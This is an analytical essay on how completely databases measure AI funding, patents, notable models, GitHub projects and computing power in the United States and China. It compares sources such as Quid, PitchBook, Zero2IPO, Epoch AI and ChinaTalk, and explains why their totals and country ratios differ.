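Databases usually learn of a funding round because someone involved publicizes it. Companies announce rounds to attract customers and staff, and investors list their holdings on their websites. Crunchbase collects these announcements and lets companies add their own records, while PitchBook's researchers search news reports and official filings. American rounds are better documented than most because a company that sells shares privately usually has to file a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

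Investment databases miss some kinds of funding rounds more than others. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) used two of the main Chinese deal databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource. They warn that both may favour high-profile, late-stage and successful deals because the records come largely from public disclosure and self-reporting.

Quid's data for 2025 also include 324 rounds of undisclosed size. Stanford HAI's average of $66.5 million per round is the total divided by the number of rounds of known size, so the 324 add nothing to the total. Even if they were all Chinese and of average size, they would add only $21.5 billion to China's $12.4 billion, and the United States would still lead by about 8 to 1. The real effect must be far smaller, since many of the 324 will be American and companies rarely withhold the size of a very large round.

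Next, someone has to decide whether the company does AI. Crunchbase and its rivals use software or staff to tag companies, and analysts add up the funding rounds of every company with an AI tag. Others, such as Quid, search company descriptions for AI terms. A description may not mention AI if the company has many products or took up AI after the description was written.

### Chinese AI companies without an AI label

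*Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens. The study, a joint project of CSET and the machine-learning company Amplyfi, used 235,000 Chinese-language documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. About 110,000 came from 36Kr, a technology and finance news site, and the rest came from web searches for terms related to AI and investment.

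One language model extracted the names of organisations. A second model classified whether each sentence containing both an organisation and an AI keyword described the organisation as active in AI. This produced about 30,000 names. The team chose 3,156 that seemed likely to have meaningful AI activity, and Chinese-speaking reviewers found that 888 were distinct companies. Most of the others were products, subsidiaries, variant names or things that weren't organisations. The reviewers then looked up each company in Crunchbase and in Zero2IPO's database.

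| | Crunchbase | Zero2IPO | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies included | 768 (86%) | 786 (89%) | 857 (97%) |
| Companies labelled or described with an AI term | 134 (15%) | 140 (16%) | 184 (21%) |

The databases included nearly all the companies but labeled only a fifth of them as AI companies. The Chinese database did hardly any better than the American one, so the language of the source material can't be the main cause of the missing labels.

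The 704 unmarked companies might have had little to do with AI, so the team checked 40 of them at random. Of these, 28 (70%) were Chinese companies with at least some meaningful AI activity. If that proportion holds for all 704, the labels missed about 490 AI companies. Assuming that all 184 marked companies were AI companies, the labels in the two databases together found about 27% of the AI companies in the sample. This estimate is uncertain because the team checked only 40 companies, but the true share is probably between a quarter and a third.

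It would be a mistake to divide China's $12.4 billion by 0.27, which would give $46 billion and cut the American lead to about 6 to 1, because the test counted companies rather than dollars. Some of the missed companies, such as the electric car maker BAIC BJEV and the television maker Sichuan Changhong, raise most of their money for purposes unrelated to AI. Others are clearly AI companies, such as Yunmu AI, which uses deep learning to process video, but a tiny start-up adds little to a national total.

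Arnold and colleagues expected the databases to be highly incomplete for the United States too, but didn't test this. If the labels miss American companies at the same rate, the ratio between the countries doesn't change. The test predates ChatGPT. Companies that use AI now have good reason to say so in their descriptions, so such omissions have probably become rarer and exaggerated claims of AI use more common.

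### The 110 billion yuan quarter

A more recent figure for China looks hard to reconcile with Quid's. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first three months of 2026, more than Quid found for the whole of 2025.

Lee doesn't name a source for the figure, but OODA Loop's *China’s AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter* (2026) traces it to Zero2IPO Research in Beijing. Zero2IPO also reported 2,568 deals worth 234.4 billion yuan across the whole Chinese venture and private equity market, so AI received nearly half the money. 窦 (2026) reports in *集富众盈（WAG）日报：一季度AI领域总投资金额超1100亿元 产业链投资机会加速涌现* that nearly 600 of the deals were in AI.

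Part of the jump is real growth. Zero2IPO reports that AI funding rose 185% from a year earlier, which implies about 38.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025. At that quarterly rate, the total for 2025 would be 154 billion yuan, or about $21 billion. Quid's $12.4 billion is 58% of that.

PitchBook's figures allow a more direct comparison because they cover almost the same months. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, count 286 Chinese AI venture deals worth $9.1 billion from January to 12 April 2026. That is fewer than half as many deals as Zero2IPO recorded and 56% of the money, even though PitchBook's count covers 12 more days.

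The same pattern appears across all industries. DealStreetAsia's *Greater China Deal Review* (2026) counts 714 start-up financings in the first quarter, worth just over $20 billion. That is 28% of the number of deals Zero2IPO reports but about 58% of the total value. English-language sources apparently include most of the big Chinese rounds but miss many small ones, which affects company counts much more than dollar totals.

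All three comparisons put the English-language sources at 56% to 58% of Zero2IPO's value. Scaling up Quid's Chinese total to match would raise it to about $22 billion and reduce the American lead from 23:1 to 13:1. This probably overcorrects, because some of the gap comes from different definitions. Zero2IPO counts private equity as well as venture capital, and its total may also include purchases by cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy shares when a company goes public. Quid's private investment series leaves out public offerings. Several Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax, listed during the quarter, and 窦 mentions that cornerstone rounds absorbed a lot of money.

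### Chinese databases disagree with one another

Switching to Chinese sources doesn't settle the total, because their figures differ. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that IT Juzi, a Beijing start-up database, counted more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) of AI funding in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The technology site Zhidx found 126.2 billion yuan for the same six months, according to 杨 (2026), *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金，77笔上亿融资流向谁？*.

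杨 explains that Zhidx counted only rounds of at least 100 million yuan, while IT Juzi also included smaller rounds and companies that make robots and chips. Small rounds can't account for much of the 174 billion yuan gap between the two totals. Filling it would take more than 1,740 of them, and Zero2IPO found only about 600 AI deals of any size in the first quarter. So most of the gap must come from robot and chip companies and from large rounds that Zhidx missed.

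Zhidx describes its list as incomplete. The list shows 46.3 billion yuan going to Beijing companies, but Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) gives more than twice that amount. The city says its figure was over 30% of the national total, which implies a national total of no more than about 317 billion yuan. That agrees well with IT Juzi's figure, although the city may have used IT Juzi's data.

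A third database, Zerone, recorded 203.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, according to 第一财经's *前三季度万亿元资金涌入股权投资市场* (2026). Zerone lists robotics separately, at 87.5 billion. Even with robotics added, its nine-month total is lower than IT Juzi's six-month total.

| Database | Period | Chinese AI funding |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | 2025 | $10.5 billion |
| Quid | 2025 | $12.4 billion |
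| Preqin | 2025 | $13.9 billion |
| PitchBook | 1 January to 12 April 2026 | $9.1 billion |
| Zero2IPO | January to March 2026 | $16.2 billion |
| Zhidx | January to June 2026 | about $19 billion |
| IT Juzi | January to June 2026 | $44.7 billion |
| Zerone | January to September 2026 | about $30 billion |

Estimates of Chinese AI funding vary so widely that they can be used to argue that it is tiny or enormous. A fair comparison of two countries needs the same database and definition for both, but a database that covers one country well often covers the other badly.

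The Chinese outlet Zhidx lists 77 Chinese AI rounds and 71 American ones, and concludes that China ranked first in number of deals. But Quid found 717 AI rounds above $50 million worldwide in 2025, or about 360 every six months. Zhidx found only 165 in six months, even though its threshold was lower, at about $15 million. It must have missed most of the American rounds, so China's lead reflects Zhidx's news sources more than the actual number of deals in each country.

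### The American total is even less certain

The three Western databases that give a Chinese total for 2025 are within about $3 billion of each other. Their American totals are much further apart. Quid reports $285.9 billion, the OECD reports $194 billion using Preqin's data, and Crunchbase reports $166 billion, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). Although Crunchbase is one of Quid's sources, the gap between their American totals is almost ten times Quid's total for China.

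The ratio of American to Chinese AI investment falls from 23 to 1 in Quid's data to 14 to 1 in Preqin's mostly because the American figure is smaller. Missing Chinese deals explain little of the drop. The OECD counts only venture capital, while Quid's series includes other private financing, and the two also classify companies differently. Stanford HAI puts private investment in generative AI companies at $170.9 billion in 2025, while the OECD puts venture investment in them at $35.3 billion. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round that year, so the OECD must have put OpenAI in another category or counted only part of the round.

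That heading may be IT infrastructure and hosting, the largest in the OECD's AI statistics. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that companies of this type received $109.3 billion, or 42% of all AI venture capital. Whether money for data centres counts as AI investment depends on what the reader wants to know, because it buys computing power for AI but also pays for land, buildings and power supplies.

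Broad labels inflate the Chinese total too. The second-largest Chinese AI deal since 2023 in PitchBook's data is a $1.53 billion round for AVATR, an electric-car maker. That round makes up 14% of China's AI total for 2024. In its test, CSET counted an electric-car maker as an AI company that Crunchbase and Zero2IPO had missed. Leaving carmakers out is probably the better choice for a measure of AI funding.

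### Money that investors have promised but not paid

Databases usually record the full amount of a funding round when the company announces it. In very large rounds, investors often pay in instalments, and some of the money may depend on the company meeting conditions. The total of announced rounds can therefore be much larger than the amount companies have received.

OpenAI's $122 billion round now makes this a serious problem. KPMG (2026) counts the whole round in the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook's worldwide AI total for that quarter was $255.5 billion, and the round accounts for almost half of it. The quarter's total exceeded the $254.4 billion for all of 2025 (Crowdfund Insider, *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*, 2026). If 1% of OpenAI's money arrived after March, a count of cash received in the quarter would fall below the 2025 total.

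Large rounds can also appear twice. Zhidx credits OpenAI with two investments worth $232 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI announced $110 billion in February, then closed the same round at $122 billion in March after more investors joined, and the two figures add up to $232 billion. Lee reports that, in PitchBook's data, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the first quarter, which fits a single OpenAI round. Removing the apparent duplicate cuts Zhidx's American total from 2.46 trillion yuan to about 1.72 trillion, and the American lead from 19:1 to 14:1.

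These errors barely affect the figures for China, where rounds are smaller. China's total is also concentrated, with DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI accounting for about 90 billion of Zhidx's 126 billion yuan, but DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan is only about $7.4 billion. Announced commitments therefore probably exaggerate the American lead. They exaggerate it most in comparisons of single quarters, because most of the promised money eventually arrives if the company does well.

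### Guidance funds

Government guidance funds are Chinese state-initiated investment funds that seek both financial returns and policy goals. Stanford HAI warns that Quid's figures don't account for such government-backed money and so probably understate Chinese investment. It cites an estimate by Beraja and colleagues that guidance funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2000 to 2023.

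Most of this money reaches companies through other funds, so Beraja and colleagues traced it using China's company registration records, which list shareholders. They started with 1,863 government funds and followed each investment through up to four layers of funds until it reached a firm that makes or sells something. This linked more than 90% of the money to such firms. They then classified a company as AI if its registered description contained any term from a list, and found 9,623 AI companies that had received government money.

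Stanford HAI puts total private investment since 2013 at $757.3 billion for the United States and $131.8 billion for China, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. The $184 billion isn't compatible with these figures, so it can't properly be added to the Chinese total. Doing so would give $315.8 billion and lower the ratio to 2.4 to 1.

Quid's figures run to the end of 2025, but the guidance-fund figures stop in mid-2023, and American investment has grown sharply since then. The growth rates in the AI Index imply that 2024 investment was about $110 billion in the United States and $9.4 billion in China. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 from Quid's totals leaves $361.5 billion for the United States and $110 billion for China, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Adding the guidance funds to China's total reduces the ratio to 1.2 to 1.

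That figure is too low because some of the state money is already in the private total. When a state fund and a private investor buy shares in the same round, databases record the whole round. Tng and George found that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in PitchBook's data for 2025. State money that passes through an intermediate fund is harder to separate, because the database may show only the last fund in the chain, which can look like any other venture investor. Across all industries, 73% of guidance-fund investment goes through such intermediaries.

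Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 had also taken private venture money, and those 4,115 account for 52% of the government funds' portfolio. If Quid had already counted that 52%, it would have missed only about $88 billion of the $184 billion.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2013–2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 5.7 |
| Plus all guidance-fund money | $757 billion | $316 billion | 2.4 |
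| Private investment to 2023, plus all guidance-fund money | $361 billion | $294 billion | 1.2 |
| Private investment to 2023, plus the 48% of guidance-fund money less likely to overlap | $361 billion | $198 billion | 1.8 |

The last row is the most defensible of the four for the years up to 2023, but it is still a rough estimate. The 52% is a share of companies, not of funding rounds, so a state fund may have invested in a separate round that Quid missed. In most of these companies, the state money came before the private money.

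The difference in how the sources define AI is a bigger worry. Beraja and colleagues used terms including "big data", "robotics" and "automation", which match 1.4 million Chinese companies. Quid's four terms are much narrower. A Chinese factory-equipment maker with "automation" in its registered description would count towards the $184 billion, while a similar American company would probably not count towards the $361 billion. Applying the broad definition to both countries would raise the American total by an unknown amount.

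American public money is missing as well, but the amount is much smaller. Lee cites Brookings data showing about $7.2 billion allocated to federal AI contracts through March 2026, and adding that to the American side would hardly change any of these ratios. The $184 billion also excludes the Chinese government's purchases of AI products, which Beraja and colleagues put at about $5.6 billion a year.

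Newer Chinese funds call for the same caution as OpenAI's round. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, and the same year it launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan. The authorities were also reportedly considering about 2 trillion yuan for data centres over five years. These amounts are targets spread over many years, and in some cases many industries, so counting them in a single year's investment would overstate what companies had received.

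### Large companies' own spending

The biggest omission from private investment data is what established companies spend out of their own revenue. Lee reports that Capital Group, an American investment manager, estimates 2025 capital spending at $425 billion for large American technology companies and $57 billion for their Chinese counterparts. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is much lower than Quid's. The estimates for 2026 are $791 billion and $118 billion, or 6.7 to 1.

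Adding this spending to Quid's private investment for 2025 gives:

United States: $285.9 billion + $425 billion = $710.9 billion

China: $12.4 billion + $57 billion = $69.4 billion

The American lead is then about 10 to 1. But this combined figure includes some capital spending that isn't for AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. It also counts some money twice, as investment in a start-up and as a cloud company's spending on the data centres the start-up pays to use. This double-counting is probably larger in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic rent huge amounts of computing power.

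This spending matters more for understanding China because a larger share of Chinese AI development happens outside the venture market. Alibaba's capital spending in April to June 2026 alone was 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion), or four-fifths of Quid's private investment total for the whole of China in 2025. ByteDance, which owns the popular chatbot Doubao, pays for its AI largely from the profits of its other businesses. It is a private company that doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can only estimate its spending.

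DeepSeek barely appeared in investment data when its model startled investors in January 2025. Its early work was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. PitchBook's list of the top Chinese deals shows none for DeepSeek until a $700 million round in August 2025. Anyone tracking Chinese AI through funding rounds would have had no reason to look at the company.

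### Britain, India and the Gulf

For most other countries, the best available check is to compare two databases, and the most striking difference is for Britain. Quid records $5.9 billion of private AI investment there in 2025, while the OECD, using Preqin, reports $13.8 billion of venture capital alone. China's total is twice Britain's in Quid's data but level with it in Preqin's. Britain is English-speaking and has good business records, so a gap this large shows that language is far from the only cause of missing deals.

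Europe as a whole received $20.9 billion in Quid's data, and the EU and Britain together received $29.6 billion in the OECD's. Both sources put Europe well ahead of China. But raising Quid's Chinese figure to about $22 billion, to match Zero2IPO's wider count, would put China roughly level with Europe. The United States ranks first either way, but whether Europe or China comes second depends on the database.

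India received $4.1 billion in Quid's data, slightly more than Germany. Foreign companies have pledged larger sums, which don't count as private investment. In December 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon said it would invest more than $35 billion there in AI and logistics by 2030. The companies have yet to spend most of this money, but even spread over several years, it would be several times what Indian start-ups receive.

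The Gulf states' money is mostly counted in other countries' totals. Databases assign investment to the company's country, so a Gulf fund that buys shares in an American AI company adds to the American total. Saudi Arabian companies received $2 billion in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates isn't among the top 15 countries, so its companies received less than $1 billion. Yet MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, is a partner in Stargate, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres.

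According to the OECD, investors in the United States supplied about $124 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, while American companies received $194 billion. The OECD's percentages imply that it knew the investor's country for about $221 billion of the $258.7 billion total. Even if American investors supplied all of the rest, at least $30 billion of the money American AI companies received came from abroad. British investors supplied $20.7 billion, one and a half times what British companies received. Ranking countries by the money their investors supplied would still put the United States first, but by a smaller margin than ranking them by the money their companies received.

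## Are counts of patents, models, code and computing power any more complete?

Investment figures measure how much money AI companies raised, while patents, AI models, software projects and computer chips are closer to what the companies made or bought with it. Which country leads depends heavily on which of these four is counted. China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12%, but five American companies own more than ten times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together.

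### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but only in the country or region whose office grants it. Examiners can take years to decide whether to grant a patent. Counts of applications are therefore larger and more up to date than counts of grants, but they include inventions that examiners later reject. China's patent office also grants cheaper "utility model" patents without a full examination, so totals that include them are much higher.

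Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, counts patent grants in PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database. PATSTAT depends on records from national offices, and some of those records have gaps. Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) lists national offices with known problems.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses data directly from the two national patent offices and counts only full patents, which China calls invention patents.

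| | Year | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, Stanford HAI | 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| AI patents, Fang and colleagues | 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| All patents, Fang and colleagues | 2023 | 895,488 | 227,499 | 3.9 |

Fang and colleagues define AI far more broadly, which roughly triples the American count but less than doubles the Chinese one. The last two rows have almost the same ratio because about a fifth of each country's patents count as AI. In these data, China's lead in AI patents reflects its lead in patents overall.

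Neither country's patent office has an official category for AI, so analysts rely on software here too. Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office trained a model to find AI patents. Fang and colleagues report that, on a hand-labelled test, only 40.5% of the patents it flagged were about AI, and it found only 37.5% of the AI patents in the test. Its total could still be nearly right, because the two errors offset each other. If AI patents are as common among all patents as they were in the test, there would be about 40.5 / 0.375 = 108 of them for every 100 patents the model flags. A list can therefore have a plausible total even when most of its entries are wrong.

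Fang and colleagues trained a better model on the same hand-labelled American patents. Of the patents it flagged, 97% were AI patents, and it found 91% of all the AI patents. They then ran it on the English abstracts and claims of Chinese patents. The Chinese patents it flagged tend to cite American AI patents and use similar vocabulary, which is encouraging. But nobody hand-labelled a sample of Chinese patents, so the error rate for the 183,302 Chinese patents is unknown.

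Patent counts can also hide which country an invention came from. Fang and colleagues count patents by the office that granted them, so a Korean company's US patent adds to the US total. Stanford HAI may do the same, since one of its charts lists the European Patent Office as if it were a country.

### Patents at home and abroad

Most inventors file first in their own country, so comparing two countries' home filings means comparing decisions made by different examiners under different laws and fees. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reports that fewer than 10% of China's patent applications are filed abroad, so the rest have been reviewed only under Chinese standards. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research that found the American and Chinese examination systems broadly comparable, so a patent that exists only in China isn't necessarily weak.

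A foreign application is still a useful signal because translation, lawyers and fees cost money, so companies usually file abroad only for inventions they expect to earn something from in that market. If the 10% figure applied to China's AI grants in 2024, at most 9,800 of them would have a foreign counterpart. The United States would be ahead on this measure if more than about 62% of its 15,920 patents had one.

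Counting only foreign filings creates a different bias. A Chinese company that makes software for Chinese hospitals has no reason to patent it in Europe, however good the software is. Swiss and Korean companies have small home markets, so they file abroad much more readily. Counting home filings therefore probably overstates China's AI capability, and counting only foreign filings probably understates it.

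Counting citations between patents reverses the ranking. American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents 29.8%. Ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents had never been cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. But inventors favour patents from their own country when citing, as researchers do with papers. American applicants must also disclose the relevant earlier patents they know about, so American patents tend to have long reference lists. Together, these two factors would raise the American total even if American and Chinese inventions were equally good.

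The same difference in reference lists may explain an apparent contradiction. Stanford HAI finds that American patents cite Chinese ones often and that Chinese patents cite American ones far less. But Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. Stanford HAI counts raw citations, while much of the analysis by Fang and colleagues adjusts for how many patents each side has.

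Patent counts also miss inventions that companies keep secret, since a patent makes the invention public. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon dominate American AI patenting, but only Google is on Stanford HAI's list of the 20 organisations that made the most notable models in 2025. In China, universities and state-owned companies hold many of the patents, so the two national totals don't cover the same kind of organisation.

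### Notable models

For 2025, the AI Index credits 50 of the models on Epoch AI's hand-picked list to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI warns that the list isn't a census. The AI Index uses full counting here too, so a model developed jointly by several countries counts once for each of them.

The list also keeps changing. Stanford HAI used a copy from 12 February 2026, but its web summary of the same chapter gives 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones, presumably from a later copy. The ratio of American to Chinese models hardly changed (1.67 in the first and 1.69 in the second), but the combined total rose by 14 models, or 18%. The AI Index reports that output of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, a drop that late additions could easily cancel.

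Each of the selection criteria could favour some countries over others:

- Citations favour work in English and carry the home bias already described, whose direction here is hard to guess.
- An advance on previous results has to show up on a test that the people choosing the models follow. Developers who aim at Chinese-language tests, or at a narrow industrial use, are less likely to meet this criterion.
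- Historical significance is a judgement, and reviewers will find it easier to judge models that the English-language press has written about.

Epoch AI hasn't measured how much these gaps matter, so there is no coverage figure for models comparable to those for papers. One advantage for Chinese companies is that many publish their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can easily notice and test them.

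Even a perfect list would count releases, and some companies release models more often than others. The list for 2025 has 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and seven from Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that Alibaba is ahead of Anthropic. Without OpenAI, the American total would be 31 and the Chinese total 30. If OpenAI had released half as many models, each twice as good, the American lead would have shrunk.

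Below the top two countries, a single decision by Epoch AI about which models to include can change the ranking. LG made four of South Korea's five models. Four other countries are tied with one model each, so one more model would put any of them ahead of the other three.

### Software on GitHub

Much AI software sits on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The AI Index found about 5.6 million AI projects there in 2025. Most are personal experiments that nobody else uses, so the Index compares countries using only the 206,880 projects with at least 10 stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. The United States had 31.7% of these projects, Europe 24.5%, China 11.0% and India 5.2%.

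Chinese developers often use domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode instead of GitHub. Stanford HAI has no data from those sites and says China's share is probably too low as a result. Assuming GitHub holds all the American projects that should be counted, China would match the American total only if GitHub held about 35% of the Chinese ones and was missing about 43,000. That is possible, but nobody has published a count, and some projects on the Chinese sites will be copies of ones on GitHub.

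China's share of these GitHub projects has been flat since 2019. The data don't show whether Chinese AI software has grown only as fast as the world total since then or Chinese developers have moved new work to domestic code-hosting sites.

Stanford HAI has also changed how its AI Index locates developers in mainland China and Hong Kong. It used to locate everyone by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Many people in mainland China and Hong Kong use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, so a programmer in Shanghai could appear to be in Los Angeles. The AI Index now uses the location these developers list in their own profiles, and still uses IP addresses everywhere else.

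This is an improvement, but people can leave their profile blank or write a joke in it. A Shanghai programmer with a VPN and a blank profile may still appear American. Each mistake like this widens the gap between the two countries by two projects, because it takes one from China and adds one to the United States. The countries would be level if about a third of the projects now credited to the United States were really Chinese. An error that large seems unlikely, but analysts should avoid comparing China's share in this edition with its share in earlier ones.

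GitHub stars have the same problem as citations. American projects have collected 30 million and Chinese ones 9 million, but a project with instructions only in Chinese will attract few stars from abroad, and stars that Chinese users give on Gitee don't count toward the GitHub total.

### AI supercomputers

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 500 such systems. They ran automated Google searches covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps, using phrases such as "AI Supercomputer" and "H100 Cluster", and used a language model to extract system names from more than 20,000 websites. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

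In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%, measured by performance in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI. The American lead grows from 5 times China's total to nearly 8 times if the unit is instead the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and each system's performance is measured in the lowest-precision format its chips support. The choice of unit matters about as much here as the choice of database does for counts of papers.

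Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. They found 43% of the H100s Meta reportedly owned, but only 3% of ByteDance's equivalent chips and none that they could attribute to Apple or Tencent. They found about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

Even so, Pilz and colleagues think their comparison between countries is sound, because their dataset seems to cover a similar share of computing power in China and in the world. The Chinese systems in the dataset amount to between 10% and 20% of the market research company IDC's estimate of China's total computing power in every year from 2020 to 2024. Pilz and colleagues couldn't find similar totals for other countries. If the dataset covered 20% of China's computing power and 10% of America's, the true American lead would be 10 to 1. If those shares were reversed, it would be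 2.5 to 1.

Trends over time are less reliable than the overall ranking. The dataset covered 10% of IDC's total for China in 2023 and 20% in 2024, so China's computing power grew 3.5-fold in the dataset that year but only 1.7-fold in IDC's figures. China's share of the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether that really happened. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unofficial chart made from a later version of the data, puts China's share at 10.8%. The drop from 15% could be real or due to another change in coverage.

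Chinese entries are less complete, partly because announcements in China often leave out the type and number of chips, give one total for several sites, or count server racks instead of chips. Chinese owners also have reason to keep quiet, because publicity about supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers.

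Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding the Chinese systems and details that would identify them. Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or begun to serve malware, and the team wanted to protect its sources. Outsiders can ask for the method, but they can't check the Chinese entries from the paper alone, as they can the American ones.

### Smuggled and rented chips

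Computing power can also be measured from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's leading AI chips from company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%.

This method doesn't depend on anyone announcing a supercomputer, but it leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it misses the smaller Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to add up everything, in H100-equivalents:

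| Source of China's computing power | Estimate | 90% range | In Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | – | Yes |
| Other Chinese chips | 204,000 | – | No |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

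On these figures, the ownership data cover only about 41% of the computing power that Chinese companies can use, which totals about 14% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents.

The number of smuggled AI chips is very hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then scales up that count to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells.

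The first method depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also relies on very few cases, and two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. One news story can therefore change the result a lot, as when ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro allegations became public.

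The existing estimates also draw on the same work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and Epoch AI modelled its second method on CNAS's work. CNAS (2025) itself estimated that smuggled chips made up anywhere from 1% to 40% of China's computing power for training AI.

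Trade records offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap fits the larger estimates but doesn't prove smuggling, since countries' trade records often disagree. Direct proof is much scarcer. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

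Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's total and complicate country rankings the most. If ByteDance trains a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, the computing power counts toward Malaysia when sorted by location and toward the United States when sorted by owner, but toward China in neither case.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely. If so, counts of China's computing power by location and by owner both leave out the computers behind some of its best models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. This objection is weak because the chips in a training run only have to communicate quickly with one another and don't need a fast connection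 to China.

In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The article describes this method as less precise than counting chips, and the two rough estimates may agree by chance.

The H100-equivalent is also a poor unit for some purposes. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100s because they are slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory, so it is good at running trained models. The unit may overstate Huawei's chips, since their real performance may fall short of their specifications.

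### Counting data centres

The number of data centres is the simplest measure of a country's computing power, but a poor one. The AI Index takes its counts from Cloudscene, a directory that lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. This puts China behind Germany and Britain, although it has far more AI computing power than either.

A count of data centres gives a small building full of office servers the same weight as a giant AI campus. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest for AI. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, yet each site would add one to its country's total. The Huawei campus also has three separate zones,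 so a directory could reasonably list it as one data centre or three.

### Which count matters most for capability?

Computing power most directly affects what a country's AI can do, because companies need it to train models and run them for customers. Patents mostly record what inventors chose to protect, and many GitHub projects have little to do with the most advanced models. The list of notable models is more relevant because it counts the AI itself, but it gives a minor update the same weight as a breakthrough.

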